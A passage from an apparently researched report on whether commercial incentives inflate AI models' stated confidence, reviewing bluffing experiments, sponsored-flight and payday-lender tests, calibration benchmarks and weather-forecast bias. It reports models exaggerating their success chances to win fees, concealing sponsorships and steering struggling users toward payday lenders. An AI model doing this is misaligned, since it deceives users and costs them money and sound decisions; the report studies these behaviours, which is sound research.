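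The assumption that the agent wants the fee is a bigger one. The fee goes to the provider, not to the language model, so the theory applies only if the provider's interest affects what the model reports, through the model's instructions or training. Arghal and colleagues argue that this influence needn't be deliberate, because other researchers have found that tuning models on human feedback can make them manipulative and flattering.

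That route is plausible, but such training need not produce the reports that earn the most. A strategic agent gains by exaggerating only when it changes the user's decision. A model that has learned to sound confident because raters like it may exaggerate just as much on tasks the user would have delegated anyway. Evidence that overconfidence was concentrated on tasks where it led users to delegate would therefore fit the theory better than evidence of general overconfidence.

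The theory fits a provider choosing a reporting policy better than a model pursuing money. Lovén and Tarkoma suggest treating the value of approval as a training weight that the developer can change, which sets the reward for gaining permission relative to the reward for accuracy. In the quadratic example, cutting this weight from 0.04 to 0.01 would lower the necessary bar from 80% to 70% and halve the largest exaggeration from 20 points to 10. But if users took the reports at face value, a developer that also collects a fee on every approved task would lose some income by cutting the weight.

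## Experiments that give a language model a stake in the user's choice

Researchers have written prompts that give a language model a stake in the user's choice, then recorded its replies to users. The replies usually served that stake. These results show what could happen if a provider wrote such a prompt, but not that any provider has.

### A model with fees to earn

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, play the agent in their Confidence Game. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, either 85% or 15%, so a false report could not be an honest error about its own ability. With the payoffs multiplied by ten and put in dollars, a finished task was worth $10 to the user, doing it herself took effort worth $5, and the agent's fee was $1. She should therefore delegate if the chance of success was above 60%.

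The prompt also gave the user's probability that the model was honest and her probability that it was able, each set to one of five values between 10% and 90%. The researchers combined these 25 pairs with four weights on the current fee relative to the next one, for 100 settings. In each setting, they asked the model for a report 20 times on an easy task and 20 times on a hard one.

The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, even though the prompt gave its chance of success as 15%. It also reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks, so it almost never understated its confidence where doing so would lose it a fee.

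The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In 16 settings where an agent that cared only about fees would bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72% of hard tasks. It also had to state the payoff it expected from each report, and its answers suggest that it bluffed less because it underestimated the gain from bluffing. In settings where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, its answers implied an average chance of 68%. It also undervalued the next fee in settings where a single failure could not cost the agent its reputation. A model that predicted users more accurately might therefore bluff more.

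However, the prompt told the model to maximise its payoff, called it "strategic" and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, so a model that bluffed was largely doing as it was asked. The bluffing rate also depended on the wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. The headline figure comes from the version with the least bluffing.

### Real mathematics questions

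Outside an experiment, nobody gives a model its true chance of success. In the mathematics test described earlier, the same model had to estimate that chance itself. Arghal and colleagues used 478 questions, some more than once, to collect 1,088 pairs of answers. Each pair had one plain answer and one given in the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
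| Answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Of the 9.6-point increase in overconfidence, only about 3.5 points came from higher stated confidence, which is exaggeration in the ordinary sense. The rest, nearly two-thirds, came from a fall in accuracy. The researchers could not explain this fall, which persisted when they shortened the game prompt, lifted the limit on answer length or removed the instruction to reason. The distinction makes no difference to a user who relies on the answer, but it matters to anyone measuring how much a stake shifts the reported probability.

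The model does seem to have exaggerated where doing so would benefit it. On 200 of the 1,088 occasions, its plain confidence was below 60%, the level at which the user should start to delegate. In the game, it reported 60% or more on 130 of those occasions (65%). Moving 130 answers from around 30% to at least 60% would raise the overall average by about 3.6 points, roughly the whole observed rise. An agent that exaggerates only when doing so changes the user's decision would be expected to produce this pattern, but chance could produce some of it too. The model's answers vary between runs, so an unusually low figure would tend to be higher the second time even without a game.

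The fall from 28.5 to 13.9 points is probably the worst result for users, because the reports became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the game, the model reported exactly 100% confidence on 56% of the questions. A user who sees the same figure on more than half her tasks can't use it to decide which of those tasks to keep.

### What a sceptical user can recover

Arghal and colleagues estimated that the bluffing in the first experiment would make a user who believed every report lose 68% of the gains she would have made with an honest agent. They attribute 71% of that loss to information that the bluffing removed from the reports, which she could not recover by being more skeptical.

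The dollar figures above show the difference between the two kinds of loss. Suppose that half the agents are honest, the others bluff on 56% of hard tasks, and 50 of the user's 100 tasks are easy. Delegating an easy task leaves her $2.50 better off on average than doing it herself, and delegating a hard one leaves her $4.50 worse off. If all the agents were honest, she would gain $125 by delegating the easy tasks. The bluffers persuade her to delegate 14 hard tasks as well, which costs her $63, about half that gain. Knowing the bluffing rate doesn't help her, because tasks with high reports still succeed about 70% of the time and are worth delegating.

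If only 30 of the tasks are easy, honest agents would bring her $75. Bluffers get about 20 hard tasks past her, which costs her $88 and leaves her $13 worse off than if she had never used an agent. If she knows the bluffing rate, she will refuse every task and save the $13, but she still misses out on the $75 that honest agents would have brought her.

The 68% is an average of such calculations over the 100 settings, each covering two rounds. It rests on some strong assumptions. The researchers measured the model's reports only in the first round. For the second, where about two-thirds of the loss occurs, they assumed that strategic agents would bluff on every hard task. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although a partial retest found a rate 11 points lower. However, 68% was the smallest loss from any prompt they tried, and the largest was 85%.

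More capable agents would do less damage, since they have fewer hard tasks to bluff about. If every agent is strategic, the trusting user's loss is 562% of the potential gains when no agents are capable, and still 36% when all of them are.

People can adjust to inflated confidence if it still separates right answers from wrong ones. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people, who were shown an AI's answers to a visual puzzle with a confidence score for each. They guessed whether each answer was right and found out after every guess. Half the answers were right, and in one version the scores were systematically too high. People who saw the inflated scores guessed correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, about as well as people who saw the uninflated scores.

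Someone who knew the right cut-off for those inflated scores, 75% instead of 50%, could have identified correct answers 97% of the time. The inflation had raised the scores without removing much information. Bluffing in the Confidence Game does remove information, because it gives some hard tasks exactly the same report as easy ones. A provider that added ten points to every figure would therefore harm an experienced user less than one that rounded every doubtful case up to 90%, even if both had the same average overconfidence.

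### Sponsored flights

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking website. Their instruction was milder, asking the assistant to favour certain sponsoring airlines without insisting on it. The customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The assistant had to recommend either a sponsored flight, priced between $1,200 and $1,500, or a similar one from another airline, priced between $500 and $699. The paper describes the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at these prices it usually cost more than double. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

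Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives the results for five of the models that were recent at the time. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the customer asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. These columns cover only the replies that still mentioned the sponsored flight, and their figures are averages of the rates that Wu and colleagues give for different customers and reasoning settings.

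| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Left out the price | Left out the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 0% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models to recommend the sponsored flight and the most likely to say nothing about the sponsorship. A single score for how well a model handles conflicts of interest would hide this difference. Wu and colleagues call these omissions concealment, though a model might leave out a sponsorship because the prompt didn't tell it to mention one and the customer didn't ask, which leaves the customer equally uninformed.

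The models that left out the price were mainly older ones, such as GPT-3.5 (92%) and Claude 3 Haiku (87%). The researchers detected no false statements about any flight's cost, length or stops, so someone who checked only whether each statement was true would have found nothing wrong with these replies.

Most models' recommendations varied with the customer's apparent wealth. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers with jobs such as neurosurgeon or law-firm partner, and to 49% of customers who, for example, worked in fast food or a warehouse. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the largest differences, at 65% and 8%. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the flight to both groups at nearly the same rate.

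Wealth may not explain all of this, because the richer customers were travelling for a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat, while the poorer ones had a family or work emergency. A model might reasonably be more careful with someone in an emergency, whatever their income. But in another test that stated the customer's funds, most models were again less likely to recommend the expensive flight when it would take a larger share of the customer's money.

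The same test set the website's commission on sponsored tickets at 1%, 10% or 20%. If the models were acting to increase the company's income, a higher commission should have made them promote the sponsored flight more strongly. The effect was weak and inconsistent, and several models promoted the flight less as the commission rose. Some models already recommended it almost every time, which left little room for an increase. Even so, the models seem to have been responding more to the instruction to favour sponsors than to the commission.

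When Wu and colleagues added a sentence telling the assistant to act only in the customer's interests, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that relied on such a sentence would need to test it on the model it used.

In the most worrying experiment, users short of money for rent, insulin or car repairs asked for advice. The prompt named two payday lenders, which make very expensive short-term loans, and told the model to promote them when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted the lenders, while the other nine models tested did so at least 60% of the time. The condition about the user's benefit gave those models an easy reason to refuse, so obedience explains this result less well than it explains the bluffing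 in the Confidence Game.

None of these experiments measured a probability. Recommending an expensive flight doesn't involve saying how likely anything is, so there is no stated confidence to compare with results. Wu and colleagues found that some models described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the customer had asked for. Grok 4.1 Fast did this in about 96% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight. Such a model might also give more favourable probabilities for the sponsored flight, but that would need a separate test, such as asking how likely each flight is to arrive on time.

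### Praise instead of money

Even a change of tone in the prompt may alter how often a model admits uncertainty. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of the model in the Confidence Game, problems such as converting numbers between bases and working out days of the week. They praised hedging when uncertain in one version of the prompt and confident, concise answers in the other.

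Ahmed and colleagues found that the model hedged on three or four of 24 problems when the prompt praised caution, depending on how much reasoning it did, and on one when the prompt praised confidence. It gave four confident wrong answers under the prompt praising caution and eight under the prompt praising confidence. Accuracy was the same under both prompts at the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, the model got 19 problems right when the prompt praised caution and 16 when it praised confidence.

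These numbers are too small to establish much, since changing a few answers would erase most of the differences. If the effect is real, a provider could make its model sound more certain without mentioning fees, sponsors or users' decisions. A prompt that asks for confident, concise answers looks like an ordinary choice of style, and the person who wrote it may have intended nothing more.

### When overstated confidence helps people

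An exaggerated probability can leave users better off if they would otherwise ignore good advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to date paintings, recognise cities from photographs, detect sarcasm and guess incomes from census data. Participants gave an answer, saw the advice and could then revise. On their own they were right between 64% and 73% of the time, depending on the task. The advice was right between 78% and 90% of the time, yet they left their answers unchanged in about half of cases. (The "AI" was in fact the average answer of earlier participants.)

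The researchers used these responses to derive a formula that would help people make better use of the advice by raising its stated confidence without changing the recommended answer. In a later trial with 100 British participants, those who saw the exaggerated figures finished 5.2 points more accurate than those who saw the original ones. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. American participants also benefited, especially on the tasks where the advice was most accurate.

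So overconfidence that brings a provider more business does not necessarily harm the customer. If the engineer keeps doing tasks that her coding agent would do better, an inflated confidence figure could help both her and the provider. But Vodrahalli and colleagues chose the amount of exaggeration that made people's final answers as accurate as possible. A provider paid by the task would earn more by exaggerating beyond that point, because users would then hand over tasks they should do themselves.

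The conditions also favoured the method, because the advice was better than the participants' own judgement, none of the tasks required an expert, and participants did not learn during the experiment which answers had been wrong. If they had, they might have started to discount the inflated figures. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is not yet suitable for practical use.

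A later experiment found the opposite effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 70% for a third of them (calibrated), 80% for another third (overconfident) and 60% for the rest (underconfident). People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. People followed the overconfident AI more often, including when it was wrong, and only 26% of them noticed that its confidence was too high.

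The two studies differ in how accurate the advice was. In the earlier study's city task, the advice was right about 87% of the time, so persuading people to follow it more often usually helped them. Extra persuasion does more damage when advice is wrong three times in ten. The effect on users depends on how often the model is right and how much they already trust it, so a provider that wanted to defend inflated confidence as a benefit to users would need evidence from its own product and customers.

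Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people, telling them during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and whether each answer had been right. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74% recognised that it was overconfident. They accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and their final results did not improve significantly. Participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment did learn to correct inflated scores, but they had 50 rounds of practice with scores that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

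## How well AI systems in use report their own confidence

Arghal and colleagues wrote the stake into the prompt of their game. Providers of commercial models have real income at stake, and researchers usually find those models overconfident when testing them on questions with known answers. But the degree of overconfidence varies so widely, even between models from firms that earn money in the same way, that income alone can't explain it.

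### Four ways to learn how sure a model is

| Form of confidence | How a user gets it | What the provider controls |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | From the programming interface, if it offers them | Whether to release them |
| Stated percentage | By asking the model | Training and hidden instructions |
| Hedging words | By reading the answer | Training and hidden instructions |
| Agreement between repeated answers | By asking the same question several times | The randomness setting and the price of each answer |

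On a multiple-choice question, the probability a model assigns to the token "B" is a natural measure of its confidence in that answer. Token probabilities are harder to use for free-form answers, because the probability of a correct answer is split between different wordings of it, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Providers can withhold token probabilities. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, used only methods that work through ordinary text, partly because providers of closed models often give access to nothing else. Apple doesn't give app developers the probabilities from the small model built into its devices, according to Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*.

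A provider can influence confidence estimates based on how often repeated answers agree, because agreement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a low temperature, a model may give the same wrong answer every time. When Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, the interface rejected any temperature setting, so they had to use the provider's default. A provider that bills by the token also earns a fee on every repeat.

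The confidence a model reports also depends on how the user asks for it. Meyer and colleagues held each answer fixed and asked for its chance of being right in three equivalent ways. Changing the wording moved the figure by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points and pushed between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. An engineer who delegates only when the reported confidence is at least 80% would have decided differently in those cases because of the wording alone. A provider that published a calibration figure could choose the wording that made its model look best.

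### Stated percentages on test questions

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on up to 8,000 text questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers 14 subjects. They also gave eight models 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro, a similar exam. For each text question, the model had to choose an answer, justify it briefly and give a probability from 1 to 100 that it was right.

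On the text questions, answers with higher stated confidence were usually more accurate, but several models were strongly overconfident. All eight models were strongly overconfident on the image questions. Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest gap on those questions, with an average confidence 10.1 points above its accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. Since confidence can't exceed 100%, the model with the largest gap was right at most about 40% of the time.

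Meyer and colleagues got much better results from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. For each model, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. The Brier scores were 0.049 for Sonnet and 0.042 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 if each model had always stated its overall success rate as its confidence.

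The models made only 17 errors in total, so these figures are rough. The questions were also easy. When a model is right 91% of the time, its average confidence can't exceed its accuracy by more than 9 points, so almost any model will look fairly well calibrated on easy questions. Claude Sonnet 5's 10.1-point gap on the image questions would have been impossible here.

Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident, because correct answers it gave with high confidence are marked wrong. Automatic marking put the two models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, but the researchers raised this to 91% and 92% after they inspected every supposed error and dropped one disputed question. In one case, the model correctly answered that the tennis player Jimmy Connors had won eight Grand Slam titles, but the key listed ten.

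In the same study, DeepSeek Flash was asked for 100 biographical claims, each with a confidence percentage. Average confidence was 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that it contradicted. Five claims are too few to measure calibration, but a reader is unlikely to take 83% as a warning that a claim may be wrong.

### Sampling answers by confidence band

Badly calibrated confidence percentages can still help someone estimate how often a model is right. Choi and colleagues sort a model's answers into bands by stated confidence, check a random sample from each band, and weight each band's result by the band's size.

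Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them with more than 80% confidence. A checker samples 90 of those 900 and 10 of the other 100, and finds 72 of the 90 and 4 of the 10 correct. The estimated accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. The checker uses the model's stated confidence only to sort the answers, so the estimate is sound even if that confidence is far too high. About 180 of the 240 errors are in the high-confidence group, so a firm that checked only the answers its model seemed unsure of would miss about three-quarters of the errors.

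Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 such audits of GPT-5.5's answers to the text questions, of which 80.5% were right. When 200 checks were shared between the confidence bands in proportion to their size, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points. Giving every band the same number of checks raised the error to 4.6 points, because many of the checks went to bands with few answers. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, and it would take perhaps 250 random checks to match the accuracy of 200 shared in proportion to band size.

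Using a second model to check answers rarely helped. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been correct 80.5% of the time. Researchers can correct for a judge's mistakes, but they need human-checked answers to measure those mistakes. For this pair, they would have needed four times as many human-checked answers as for checking GPT-5.5 directly. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model saved any human work on the text questions, and none did on the image questions.

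### A model that is always 99% sure

Sorting answers by confidence is useless if a model gives nearly every answer the same figure. Pandey and colleagues found this problem in Apple's on-device model, which other firms can use in their apps. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Of 3,019 short answers given with at least 80% confidence, 858 (28%) were right.

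Little else in the answers would have helped users spot the errors. A program trained to separate right answers from wrong ones using 15 visible features, such as length, readability and hedging words, did barely better than chance.

Apple's model also confidently made up answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. Three downloadable models of similar size did this on 7% to 26% of the questions. Yet Apple's model refused to summarise 18% of 310 harmless texts, and the others refused none. A firm that inflated its model's confidence to win business would have little reason to make it refuse harmless requests, so poor tuning seems a likelier explanation than deliberate inflation.

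Checking whether repeated answers agreed worked much better than relying on stated confidence. Pandey and colleagues asked a model for five answers to each question and withheld the reply when the answers disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, the model alone got 44 right and 59 wrong. With the filter, it answered only 29 and got 24 right. The filter removed 54 wrong answers but also 20 right ones, and it required five times as much computing.

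Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, found agreement less informative than stated confidence. Agreement worked about equally well in both studies, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 75% to 79% of the time, but the stated percentages were nearly useless from Apple's model and very informative from Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently. In 6 of the 17 errors in Meyer and colleagues' test, all three repeats gave the same wrong answer.

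Apple's published test results are for a different version of the model, specialised for particular tasks, which outside developers can't use. Pandey and colleagues don't accuse Apple of misconduct and accept that those results may be accurate. But outsiders can't check them, and developers can learn little from them about the model that will run in their apps.

### How often models guess

Most users never ask for a confidence percentage and get either an answer or an admission that the model doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate". This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

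The rates below come from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Each model ran at its highest reported effort setting.

| Model | Provider | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
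| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The rate doesn't measure a model's knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, while Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus showed more knowledge, but Carbon's answers were more reliable. Leaving aside partial answers, about 93% of Carbon's were right, compared with 79% of Opus's.

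The rate also doesn't measure calibration, because its definition counts a wrong answer in full even if the model adds that it is only 30% sure. The rate depends on the choice of questions too. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon on an earlier version of the test. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, and Argon's rate dropped to 4% while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed.

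### Overconfidence without a motive

Models may guess because their training rewards it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, compares language models to students facing a hard exam. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The paper calls for changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the other tests still rewarding guesses.

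Under this explanation, providers face commercial pressure but need not intend to mislead anyone. They advertise their benchmark scores, and Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that grading without penalties for wrong answers encourages labs, as well as their models, to attempt every question. A provider could train for a higher score without considering how the guesses affect users.

Human ratings have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reward models used in training learn raters' preference for confident and fluent text. Users may share this preference, since people in the experiment by Li and colleagues followed the overconfident AI more often than the calibrated one. A provider that trains a model on its customers' ratings may therefore make it overconfident.

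The football bettors Levitt studied also got worse terms because of their preferences, but they could see the odds before they bet. A user who prefers confident answers usually can't tell how much accuracy she is giving up.

### What providers earn from an answer

OpenAI charges developers $8 for every million tokens that GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 for every million that it writes. It therefore earns 2 cents for writing a 500-token answer, whether the answer contains a guess or an admission of ignorance. Longer jobs bring in far more. Artificial Analysis reports that the tasks in its main index cost an average of $7.76 each with Gemini 4 Carbon and $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5. A provider can thus gain much more from overconfidence that leads a user to delegate a long task than from overconfidence about a trivia question.

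Advertising adds another source of income. OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test adverts in the free version of ChatGPT. Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had already put adverts in AI products. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called the combination of adverts and AI "unsettling". Within six weeks, the trial was reportedly bringing in about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

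*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the adverts that may appear below answers on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans. Advertisers pay by the view or click, and an auction selects adverts mainly by their relevance to the conversation. OpenAI states that it labels the adverts clearly, keeps them visually separate and does not let them influence answers. Google's adverts can appear above, below or, in some markets, inside its AI Overviews (the AI summaries in its search results).

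OpenAI earns the same from an advert sold by the view whatever probability the answer above it contains. It gains from more conversations, much as a betting exchange that charges commission gains from more bets. The effect of payment by the click is harder to predict. A reader might click on an advertised hotel because the answer praised it, or because the answer was doubtful about every other hotel. A researcher checking whether adverts skew the confidence stated in answers would have to decide in advance which of these to test.

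OpenAI's promise also covers only the influence of adverts. OpenAI would not break it by tuning ChatGPT to sound more confident in general, even if this attracted more people to see the adverts.

*Ads for Agents* (2026) reports that users often fail to recognise adverts within chatbot answers even when the answer discloses them, so keeping adverts outside the answer offers some protection. The paper itself examines adverts in the results that outside tools send back to an AI agent. The model reads these adverts, and they could affect its advice even if the AI provider earns nothing from them.

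A provider that earned a commission on purchases would have a more direct stake in what its assistant recommends. Schneier on Security asks whether an assistant might recommend an airline or hotel chain because its provider gets a kickback for every mention, but gives no example of such a payment.

### Do the errors grow with the stake?

Fees don't seem to cause the guessing, because models sold in the same way guess at very different rates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge developers by the token, yet their models' rates range from 4% to 59%. Google charges the same for Carbon and Argon, but Carbon's rate is nearly three times as high.

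Rates also change quickly within one firm. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. On the newer version of the test, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs 20% less per token. OpenAI charged by the token throughout, so changes in training probably explain these shifts better than changes in its interests.

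Google may guess less because it has less at stake, but three firms are too few to establish this, since almost any difference between them would fit some explanation. Advertising typically accounts for 80% to 90% of Google's revenue, so fees for using its models matter less to it than to Anthropic. But Google was already an advertising company when it released its earlier models, and Artificial Analysis attributes part of Argon's improvement over those models to fewer hallucinations.

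Overconfidence also appears where the provider has little to gain from it. Apple's model runs on the customer's device, so Apple earns no computing fee from an extra answer. Of the eight models in Choi and colleagues' image test, three can be downloaded and run without paying the developer, and all three were overconfident.

None of this rules out shading. In Arghal and colleagues' mathematics test, the stake added about 10 points to overconfidence. An effect that size could easily go unnoticed among models whose guessing rates differ by 55 points for other reasons. The tests also consist mostly of short questions, which earn a provider a few cents at most. Shading would be more profitable on long tasks and purchases, where there are few measurements of stated confidence.

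A better test would compare the same model with and without a financial stake, but no study appears to have done this with a commercial model in paid and unpaid settings. *Just Ask for a Table* comes closest. It tests whether twelve models follow an operator's instruction to favour sponsored products, but the researchers supplied the instruction themselves.

Researchers could use ChatGPT's plans to test whether adverts affect its answers, because people on the Free and Go plans may see adverts while those on more expensive plans don't. They could put the same questions to the same model on a plan with adverts and on one without, ask for a percentage each time and score the answers. They would have to confirm that both plans used the same model, since free users may get a smaller one. Some questions should be about things that advertisers sell, such as whether a particular suitcase will survive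 a year of weekly flights, and others about subjects with no advertisers. If adverts influenced the answers, the difference between the plans should be larger for questions about things that advertisers sell.

If the model is right about 80% of the time, the comparison would need roughly 2,000 scored answers for each combination of plan and subject to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect.

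Comparing the two plans would also miss any confidence the provider had trained into the model for everybody, because both plans would share it. To find that, researchers would have to compare the model from before and after that training, and usually only the provider has both versions.

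## Forecasts sold by other firms with a stake in the response

Other kinds of firm have also gained from how people responded to predictions they sold. Outsiders checked the figures in three American cases. The Weather Channel published chances of rain that were too high. Epic Systems, which sells hospital software, and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, published accuracy figures that others could not reproduce under more realistic conditions. The probabilities themselves were skewed only in the weather case.

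### Too much rain on The Weather Channel

*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the company's forecasts with rainfall records from 42 US locations between November 2004 and January 2006. The company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained on 5.5% of those occasions. The exaggeration was in the low forecasts, since same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

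A roofer who stops work whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 10% would have lost every day with a same-day forecast of 20%, although the true chance on those days was about 5.5%. Yet replacing all of those forecasts with 5.5% would have improved the company's Brier score only from 0.095 to about 0.089.

*The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes the statistician Nate Silver's commercial explanation for The Weather Channel's bias towards forecasting rain. Silver wrote that people forgive an unexpectedly dry day but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told him that if the forecasts didn't have this bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". Econlib, an economics website, quotes a passage from Silver's book in which he calls the exaggeration deliberate and attributes it to the company's economic incentives.

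Bickel and Kim, whom Rose had also helped, suggested a more mundane cause. The company's forecasters adjusted the probability only indirectly, by changing a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then altered the underlying numbers as little as it could to match. The software counted any probability up to 29% as a dry forecast, and it seems to have treated all of those probabilities as nearly equivalent.

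Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to fix a clumsy tool if its errors don't annoy customers. Rose's remark is unusually good evidence of a motive because it comes from an insider. But it describes what would happen without the bias, and doesn't establish that anyone created the bias deliberately.

The seasonal pattern doesn't show which explanation is right either. Same-day forecasts were 8.6 points too high on average from April to September, and 2.9 points too high from October to March. This fits Silver's explanation, since people presumably plan more picnics in summer, but it also fits Bickel and Kim's, since summer brings more isolated thunderstorms for forecasters to add by hand.

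The company deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, report that it believed users would read 50% as a lack of knowledge. In the earlier data, its forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Forecasters rarely edited these long-range figures, so the avoidance was probably built into the software. The long-range forecasts were also greatly overconfident. At nine days ahead, whatever chance the company forecast, it rained no more than 32% of the time.

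### The government's forecasts and a later check

According to ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019), the forecast analyst Eric Floehr found that The Weather Channel and its rival AccuWeather regularly overstated the chance of rain. He found that predictions from the National Weather Service, a government agency that doesn't depend on keeping an audience, were closer to what happened. The Weather Channel's bias meets two conditions of the test for shading: it suited the seller, and a forecaster without the same stake did not share it.

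Floehr then joined Bickel and Kim for a much larger study of 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The table compares its results for next-day forecasts with those from the earlier study.

| Forecaster | Average forecast, April–September | Rain fell | Average forecast, October–March | Rain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–06 | 26.2% | 19.8% | 22.9% | 21.5% |
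| The Weather Channel, 2008–10 | 22.5% | 21.8% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| National Weather Service, 2008–10 | 18.9% | 22.0% | 20.1% | 21.8% |

The Weather Channel's summer bias had almost disappeared, but its winter bias had grown. Its next-day bias over the whole year had roughly halved. Bickel and colleagues found that rain followed 17% of the company's 20% forecasts in the south-eastern states. That is much better than 5.5%, but it covers forecasts from one to nine days ahead and excludes the same-day forecasts, which had done badly.

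The improvement came before Silver's article, when the company still needed viewers. This suggests that much of the original bias came from the company's methods, whatever its motive for not changing them. The two studies also used different locations, which may explain some of the change.

In the later data, the National Weather Service forecast too little rain. This may be partly because its website did not display a 0% chance and usually left out 10% as well, and the researchers counted every blank as 0%.

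Even so, the Service's forecasts were more useful. Its next-day forecasts reduced the Brier score by 47% in the cooler months and 36% in the warmer ones, compared with quoting the average chance of rain every day. The Weather Channel's reduced it by 42% and 33%. The Service had a shorter lead time in western states, but it also did better in the Northeast, where the lead times were the same. By 2008–10, The Weather Channel's forecasts had a smaller average bias than the Service's but were less accurate.

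### Epic's sepsis model

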